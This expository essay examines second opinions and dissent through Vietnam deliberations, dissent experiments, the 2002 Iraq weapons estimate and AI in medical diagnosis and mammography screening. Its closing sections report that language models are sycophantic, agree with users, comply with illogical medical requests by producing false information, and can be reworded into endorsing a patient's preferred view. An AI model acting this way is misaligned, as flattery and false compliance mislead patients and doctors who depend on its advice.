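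Other documents make the July hearing look less open. On July 1, Bundy sent Johnson the competing papers with a note predicting that he would want to listen hard to Ball and then reject his proposal, leaving a narrower choice between the other two. On July 17, McNamara's deputy cabled him in Saigon that the president currently intended to approve the troop increase. Ball spoke four days later. Johnson may still have been uncertain and could have changed his mind, but by then the burden of proof was on Ball.

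Both readings can be right because they concern different questions. Johnson heard Ball's arguments in detail more than once, but he didn't have officials work out Ball's option as they did McNamara's, with schedules, costs and a negotiating plan. Ball was one official with a few helpers, competing against the Defense Department, so George's condition that advocates have comparable resources wasn't met. By contrast, Kennan's and Conolly's teams each had about six weeks, a staff and two hours to present.

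George noted that in 1970 a State Department task force called the lack of a system for challenging policy "a major weakness" and recommended adversary proceedings at several levels of the department.

### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Ball believed what he argued, but a leader can also order someone to disagree. Janis recommended a devil's advocate as one protection against groupthink, but George doubted that it would help much. Psychologists and management researchers have tested the idea in two ways, and the results depend on what they compared the devil's advocate with.

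Assigned dissent tends to help when the alternative is no dissent. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Some groups aimed for consensus. In others, part of the group either criticized the rest's proposal (devil's advocacy) or developed a rival plan from opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry, which resembles Solarium). Judges rated the recommendations from both kinds of dissenting groups higher than those from the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than a single expert's unchallenged recommendation.

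Assigned dissent is less effective than sincere dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared the two in a pair of studies. In one, a group member argued for a minority position, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate openly assigned by the researchers. The other members either did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it contradicted the role. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than the devil's advocate in all three cases. The role itself therefore seems to weaken the effect, even when the person playing it agrees with the argument. In the other study, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

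Nemeth's group measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions rather than the quality of a decision with consequences. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) came somewhat closer to real decisions. They had 201 employees and managers work on a business case in groups of three. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed. Half of each kind used a devil's advocate. When groups could request more information, they tended to ask for articles that supported their choice. A member who really disagreed reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

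Real disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile of job candidates, like the one Stasser and Titus used. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favorite almost never found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favorites did better, even if every favorite was wrong, and they did better still if one member already preferred the best candidate. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, but they tested far fewer groups.

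These experiments put strangers together for an hour or two, and none of the dissenters had a career to lose, so the results probably overstate how easy it is to get sincere dissent. In Johnson's government, Vice President Humphrey was excluded from Vietnam deliberations after he argued against escalation in 1965.

A numerical example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of dissent. Suppose that half of all plans are sound, and that a sincere adviser objects to 20% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. If she objects, the chance that the plan is sound falls from 50% to 22% (0.2 ÷ 0.9). If she doesn't, it rises to 73% (0.8 ÷ 1.1). A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 50%, and the leader can learn only from the arguments.

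Calling a sincere dissenter like Ball a devil's advocate, even kindly, is harmful because a leader who sees him that way misses most of the warning. By July 1965, Johnson expected Ball to object, and he learned little from another objection that he hadn't known in February. He would have learned more from an adviser who had supported the bombing and then changed his mind about the troops, but few of his advisers had any reason to volunteer such a change of mind.

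## The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

Advisers can debate a policy well and still go wrong if they all rely on false information. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies jointly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991. The group's findings provide a reference standard, which the decisions on Cuba and Vietnam lack.

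Two official inquiries examined the mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004, and its members approved the findings unanimously (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, 2004). They judged that the estimate's conclusions were "either overstated" or unsupported by the underlying reporting (PBS, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004). A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in March 2005. Its chapter on Iraq details which officials knew what (WMD Commission, *Case Study*).

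### Several agencies, one estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint written judgment by the American intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council oversees the draft, the agencies comment on it, and their representatives meet to settle the text. An agency that disagrees can add a dissent. The process normally takes several months, but Senator Richard Durbin asked for the Iraq estimate on September 9, 2002, and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies therefore held one very long meeting instead of several.

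The participants included the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Energy Department, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the agencies that intercept communications and analyze satellite images, and the intelligence branches of the armed services. These agencies have separate staffs, answer to different departments and employ different specialists, so this looks like plural counsel. But an estimate gives each agency an equal voice regardless of how much it knows about the subject. One senior official complained to the WMD Commission that the FBI "has the same vote" as the Energy Department.

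### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy, and later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a weapon, or as the bodies of artillery rockets. The question of which use Iraq intended was largely technical, and the agencies had samples to examine.

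| Agency | Most likely use of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Centrifuges | Yes, and the tubes were essential evidence |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes, because of other purchases and activities |
| INR | Rockets | At most to a limited extent |

The agencies responsible for intercepts and satellite images sided with the CIA and the DIA, although both kinds of evidence had generally been of little help on the nuclear question.

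The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, judged the tubes too narrow and too thick-walled to make good centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. The government's experts on conventional weapons, at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. A president who deferred to the specialists in each field would have heard that the tubes suited neither use.

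The measurements of Iraq's existing rockets should have settled most of the dispute. Those rockets used tubes of the same alloy and exact dimensions as the disputed tubes, and Iraq had declared them to international inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published detailed measurements in August 2001, but the Army center's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had been unaware of them. CIA analysts nevertheless became more confident because the Army center agreed with them. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied, the agency declined because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

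The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group agreed, although it found some inconsistencies. Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad, so the CIA had some reason to wonder about the strict specifications.

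### A majority with incompatible reasons

Every agency except INR agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but they relied on different evidence. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the aluminum tubes. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes as evidence and relied on other intelligence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Those reports turned out to rest on forged documents.

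If each of the three positions in the table gets one vote, two reject the tubes as evidence and two consider the remaining evidence insufficient, yet two accept the conclusion. Legal theorists use the term "doctrinal paradox" for this pattern, in which a majority accepts a conclusion even though majorities reject each of the reasons for it.

The estimate's phrase "most agencies" concealed this problem. The WMD Commission thought a plain statement of each agency's view might have exposed it.

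### Where readers could find the dissent

Readers with access to the classified estimate could find the disagreement. The opening paragraph of FAS's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), a declassified copy of the summary, refers them to INR's alternative view at the end. The CIA also told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but added that they all agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. That was true, but it didn't show that Iraq intended to use them that way.

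In May 2002, the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, which the National Intelligence Council prepared in parallel with the classified estimate. When officials later tried to make the two match, they dropped qualifications such as "we assess" from the classified summary. According to Carnegie Endowment (2004), the public version omitted the dissents by the Energy Department, the Air Force and INR, as well as the box that gave confidence levels. It often referred to what "most analysts" believed, so readers could have thought that only a few individuals disagreed, when whole agencies did, including the one with the most nuclear expertise.

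The White House released parts of the classified text in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia published a copy that marks the passages missing from the October 2002 version. A year after the White House release, the CIA would still release text from only 14 of the estimate's 93 pages (National Security Archive, 2004).

### Curveball

The agencies had much less to argue about on biological weapons, because most of their information came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him but refused to let American officers question him. It passed his information to the DIA's human intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's service did not try to check whether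 he was truthful, because it considered itself only a "conduit".

Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. In 2002, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that it did, largely because of reports from a source code-named Curveball. They attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile production plants to multiple sources, but the other three had provided only one report each. One of them took back his account in 2003. The DIA had identified another as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again.

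The warnings about Curveball reached different people at different times.

| When | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official who met him once thought he was badly hungover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English although the foreign service had said he spoke none | CIA officials and biological weapons analysts |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across a route that his mobile plants supposedly used | Analysts, who suspected an Iraqi deception |
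| April 2002 | A second foreign service said some of his behavior was typical of fabricators | CIA officials and biological weapons analysts |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling him called him "crazy" and possibly a fabricator | A CIA operations division, which says it passed the warning on |

The CIA did not share its operational information about Curveball with analysts at other agencies, so the agencies that joined in the judgment knew less than the CIA about the man on whom the judgment depended.

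The division chief who heard the last warning told the WMD Commission he had thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew how much depended on Curveball but trusted him. On December 19, 2002, an official from the operations division argued with one of those analysts about whether to rely on him. The official said the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had visited certain places, not that anyone made weapons there. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and seems to have won the argument.

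Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. He had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody had told him about the doubts about Curveball. The CIA's director and deputy director denied that anyone had warned them, while the division chief said he had warned both. The commission was confident that the doubts had reached the deputy director in some form.

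When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the mobile weapons labs had taken. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq when, by his account, he was present at a deadly accident in a biological weapons plant. The CIA concluded that he had invented his story, possibly to obtain permanent asylum.

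### Many readers of one source

Having several agencies read the same report adds little to having one read it. Suppose that the mobile plants are equally likely to exist or not, and that a source is twice as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't.

| Basis for the claim | Chance that the plants exist |
|---|---|
| One source, accepted by one agency | 67% |
| The same source, accepted by six agencies | 67% |
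| Two independent sources | 80% |
| Four independent sources | 94% |
| One source who would tell the story either way | 50% |

Each independent source doubles the odds, so four of them raise the odds from even to 16 to 1, or 94%. If six agencies accept one source's report, the odds are still only 2 to 1. The same thing happens in the first section when two of the three advisers repeat the other's judgment. George lists a president's reliance on a single channel of information as a malfunction, but this reliance is harder to notice when several agencies have signed the result.

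Additional agencies can still help if they check different things. American contractors, for example, confirmed that the plant Curveball described was feasible. But Curveball, a trained chemical engineer, could have invented a feasible plant, so this did little to show whether he was lying. To find out, the agencies needed access to him or to someone else with firsthand knowledge.

Analysts also usually couldn't tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or several, and the president's daily briefings could make one source's repeated claims look like accumulating evidence. Foreign intelligence services shared reports with one another without identifying the sources, which, according to the WMD Commission, helps explain why Western services seemed to agree about Iraq. An allied government's agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, even if its analysts had worked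 separately.

The mistake about biological weapons also contributed to a mistake about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons program. They changed their minds because of Curveball's reports, since they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

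More sources might not have corrected the estimate, because the agencies shared an assumption as well as a source. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq's nuclear program had been much larger than they had thought, and they were determined not to be fooled again. They often treated missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Several human sources said before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. The commission concluded that "most analysts were thinking the same thing", a problem that sharing more information between agencies would not have fixed.

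### Political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgment because of political pressure, and the CIA's ombudsman for politicization reached the same conclusion. The analysts all denied it too. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq, was much more critical. beSpacific's *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) summarizes his argument that the Bush administration disregarded the agencies' expertise, politicized the intelligence process and chose unrepresentative raw reports to make its public case.

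These accounts partly answer different questions. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence, and the Senate committee left that subject for a later report, as Levi (2004) explained in *Technical Difficulties*. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Pillar treated the public use of intelligence as a separate kind of politicization. A government can exaggerate an estimate in public without having influenced what the analysts wrote.

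The accounts also overlap. The commission quotes, without naming him, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the post Pillar held from 2000 to 2005. The officer described a "zeitgeist" of interest in Iraq's weapons and a growing conviction among analysts that war was inevitable. But he said he didn't see how the analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had.

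The timing supports the commission on one important point. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, after Curveball began talking and before George W. Bush became president. His administration can't have caused that change, though it could have made analysts less willing to reconsider it in 2002.

The analysts' denials are weaker evidence because people often don't notice what influences them, as the randomized trial with skin biopsies showed. The Energy Department's analyst denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department didn't want to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear program. A former senior intelligence official said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". An agency can adjust its conclusions to what it expects policymakers to want without being told to.

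Analysts also had an incentive to lean toward the worst case, because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They leaned that way without telling readers. Some also said that managers at the CIA's weapons analysis center rewarded conclusions that fit the consensus. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the center's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for all CIA analysts was 23%, so the problem wasn't unique to the center.

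This dispute affects what the remedy should be. The commission wanted policymakers to question analysts harder, but Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the White House might have caused the problem by pushing analysts too much. Both could be right if officials pushed mainly against conclusions they disliked. Asking how many sources support a claim is useful if officials also ask it about claims they welcome.

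### Reforms to sourcing and dissent

By March 2005, the agencies had begun to change how they handled sources. In September 2004, the CIA's operations directorate introduced more informative descriptions of its sources, partly to help analysts tell whether reports came from different sources or repeated the same one. The DIA's human intelligence service began to attach warnings to a fabricator's old reports when it reissued them. Agencies that collect intelligence now had to check the reliability of their sources for each National Intelligence Estimate, and their officers took part in preparing it from the early stages. These changes addressed specific earlier failures. For example, a DIA official who knew about the fabricator had attended the meetings on Powell's speech without realizing that it used the man's information.

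To encourage dissent, Congress required the agencies to set up mechanisms for alternative analysis. The WMD Commission went further and proposed a formal system of competing and even deliberately contrarian analysis, with groups "licensed to be troublesome". It warned that these groups must not limit themselves to arguing that a threat is worse than everyone thinks. It also wanted analysts to test alternative explanations throughout their work, because a contrarian group that reviews a finished judgment comes in late in the process.

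According to RFE/RL, the commission also wanted the new director of national intelligence to have the authority to settle disputes between agencies. That could help when agencies disagree over who should collect information. But if the director settled disputes over evidence too, the president could lose the warning that a dissent provides.

There is little evidence of how well the changes worked. The commission found that recent estimates were more candid about gaps, weak sources and differing views, but thought it was too early to judge the new procedures for estimates. More candid estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, and it can take years to learn whether one was right. The agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which finished papers relied on a given source. The CIA's weapons analysis center, whose analysts now agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, had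 still not published a correction.

Better sharing of information might not have prevented the Curveball mistake either. The CIA's analysts had received several warnings about him but continued to believe him. No change to American procedures could force a foreign service to let them question him. The agencies could still have told policymakers that the claim rested almost entirely on a man they could not question.

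## AI models as second opinions in diagnosis and screening

Agreement among AI models trained on much the same text could mean less than it seems, as it did in 2002 among American agencies that relied on the same source about Iraq's biological weapons. AI opinions are cheap enough for doctors to get one on every case, so it matters whether they add a separate judgment. Researchers have studied this question in breast cancer screening, where software has taken over part of the second reader's work, and in diagnosis, where they have tested language models (the systems behind chatbots) as advisers to doctors.

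### Two radiologists for each mammogram

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two radiologists in Germany must read independently, and each may interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

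Double reading is a routine second opinion for every woman screened, whether or not anyone has doubts. It takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists. It also misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German screening program detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

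In the AI group, the program Transpara (version 1.7) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display the marks only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

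Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
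| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled only 83 more women, so the number of false alarms was almost the same with AI (772) as without it (765).

The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers set out to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they did. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

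The increase in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even at the favorable end of the margin of error, the drop would have been only about 33. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer early is useful if it would have come to light later, but otherwise leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers (those that haven't invaded nearby tissue). This suggests that much of the gain was useful, but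 the trial did not measure deaths.

### What the software added

The software both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The sorting was probably important. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same was true in MASAI, about 1 in 18 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the rest. Radiologists who know this can concentrate on the few scans most likely to show cancer.

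The radiologist's judgment was therefore not independent of the software's. The skin biopsy studies showed that a known diagnosis sways doctors, and a low score could make a radiologist less careful with a scan that nobody else will read. About 13% of the cancers in the study of past mammograms had scores below 10. In MASAI, the benefits outweighed any such harm overall, but the trial does not rule out the harm. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, and those who read alone may have been more careful because no colleague would catch a mistake.

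*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than the conventional method and kept the judgments independent, but it didn't save the second radiologist's time.

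The software meets the other two conditions fairly well. It analyzes the mammogram itself rather than someone's description of it, although a radiologist can also recall a woman because of symptoms she reports. Its maker profits from its use, but a Swedish charity and public bodies paid for the trial.

A more accurate program isn't necessarily a better second reader. The study of past mammograms also tested version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as version 1.7 (45.0%). The update improved the software on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on those they had missed, some of which may not have been visible yet.

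The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists other limitations of MASAI. The trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A larger trial, launched in England in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

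### Groups of doctors and language models

A screening program only has to decide whether to recall a woman, but a patient with a fever and a rash could have any of hundreds of diseases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested whether mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnose such open-ended cases more accurately than groups of either alone. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals, and 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had given there. They gave the same cases to five models from different companies: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4.

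The doctors and models never saw one another's answers. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses in order, and each doctor listed one or more. The researchers gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then multiplied the points by a weight that reflected the accuracy of the doctor or model that had listed it. The diagnosis with the most total points became the group's first choice.

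This method can find the right answer even when every member of the group ranks a wrong one first. Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weight, and each puts a different wrong disease first and the right one second. The right disease gets 1.5 points and each wrong one gets 1. But if both models put the same wrong disease first, that disease gets 2 points and wins.

Groups of doctors and AI models outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. Adding the best model to a group of doctors improved accuracy more than adding another doctor did. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little. The five models combined outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding a single doctor still improved the result.

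Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, most often in first place. Individual doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. Models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when both were wrong. In a mixed group, wrong answers therefore tended to be spread across different diagnoses, while right answers added up.

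A model added less to a larger group of doctors. Groups of five doctors missed the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases, and the models supplied it in 17% to 32% of those missed cases.

Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, so routine cases were probably less common than in a clinic, and Zöller and colleagues consider the gains an upper limit. The five models are also now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct, and adding a much weaker adviser can lower a group's accuracy. The study is good evidence for combining advisers who make different errors, but it can't show how much a doctor would add to the best models of 2026.

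### Asking the AI before or after

In practice, doctors and AI models see each other's answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in a randomized trial with 70 American doctors in December 2024 and January 2025. The doctors worked on up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on both.

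In one group, 27 doctors consulted the AI before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered on their own, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and revised their answers after reading its response. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before consulting the AI | 75% |
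| Doctors who consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to its median score of 89.5%. The three-point difference between consulting the AI first and consulting it second could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Consulting it second raised the score on this part in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case, since the 75% is the same doctors' score on their initial answers.

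These results seem to favor asking the AI first, but a doctor could score 85% largely by adopting the answers of a model that scores 87%. This would help the patient, but the doctor's agreement would then be weak evidence that the model was right.

The model was also influenced by the doctors. The researchers had told it to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors pasted the case and their answers into the same conversation. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues ran this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but a gap between about 14 cases and one is unlikely to be chance. Between 96% and 97% of the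 doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Those who consulted it second may have gained some of that confidence because the model repeated their own ideas.

Blinding is much easier to arrange with a language model than with a human consultant. A doctor can paste the case into a new conversation, save the answer, and only then ask the model to compare it with their own diagnosis. The doctor can later get another blind opinion by starting a separate conversation, whereas a pathologist can't give a blind opinion after reading the first report.

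Doctors who use the same model may also become more alike. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors' accuracy on extremely rare diseases varied widely without AI but ranged only from 47% to 50% with it. This narrowing helps the weaker doctors, but if it happens because they all follow the model, a patient who consults two of them mostly gets the model's opinion both times.

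### When two models agree

A user who doubts one model can easily ask another company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on a set that mostly had ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

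Models' wrong answers overlapped more when the models came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

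The comparison with random choices exaggerates the problem somewhat. People would also choose the same wrong options more often than chance, because some are more tempting than others. And if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that counts as a mistake.

People's errors are correlated too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Simulated committees deciding by majority vote were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent, so they got only about a third of the possible gain. Even so, Zöller and colleagues' comparison favors pairing a model with a doctor over pairing it with another model.

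Kim and colleagues describe two other 2025 studies with similar results. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. All of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced. If the overlap in errors keeps rising with accuracy, current models may share more of their remaining errors, but researchers would have to measure this.

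A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 33% | 2% |
| Same wrong answers more often | 4% | 60% | 4% |
| Same wrong answers, and wrong on the same questions more often | 12% | 60% | 9% |

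In the last row, both models are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 12%. They give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, or 7.2% of all questions, so about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong (7.2 out of 79.2). The 60% is Kim and colleagues' figure, and the 12% is an assumption. Agreement still lowers the user's risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 9%, but a user who assumed the models were independent would put the risk at 2%.

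Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked their answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. A hospital that checked one model's diagnoses with another could therefore underestimate the first model's error rate. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning, as it was among pathologists.

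### Models that agree with their users

A language model has no financial stake in an operation, but its training can still bias its advice. Developers tune models with human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with or flatter them. This probably makes models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to say what the user seems to want to hear. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. A model from a different company has therefore probably been trained under similar incentives.

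*When helpfulness backfires* tested models with illogical requests for medical information. The models complied and produced false information, even when they had the knowledge to recognize that the requests were illogical. The researchers warn that a simple error in a prompt could have the same effect. Patients are especially at risk because they may not know enough to notice a false premise in their question.

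Adopting a user's diagnosis isn't always a mistake, since the user may be right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested for harmful influence by giving a model the same case in neutral wording, with a hint toward a particular wrong diagnosis, and with a hint that appealed to authority. The researchers then looked for cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis under the neutral wording but switched to the wrong one after a hint. Everett and colleagues' overlap figures can't separate harmful from harmless influence, because they don't show whether the diagnoses the model adopted were right.

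Sycophancy also makes opinion shopping easier. A patient who wants to avoid surgery can reword the question until a model agrees, in a few minutes and without telling any doctor. A worried patient may do this without intending to. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that a model may soothe an anxious patient while treating an irrational fear as plausible, whereas a skilled clinician would help the patient test it.

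### What the user leaves out

A language model usually sees only what its user typed. Someone who describes chest pain as heartburn, and doesn't mention that it comes on when climbing stairs, gives the model their own explanation and only some of the facts. A doctor could ask what brings on the pain, examine the patient and order a heart tracing. The studies by Zöller and Everett don't test this ability to gather information, because the written cases already contained the relevant history, examination and test results. Everett and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

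Using AI during the consultation might help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who had AI assistance while seeing simulated patients had the right diagnosis in their top three 75% of the time, versus 62% for those without it, after statistical adjustment. The study compared AI assistance with none, so it can't show whether the same AI would have helped less if doctors had typed in a summary afterwards.

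Patients who consult a model on their own can get better advice by giving it the full text of their test results instead of describing them. If the results include the first doctor's conclusion, patients should leave it out until the model has answered.
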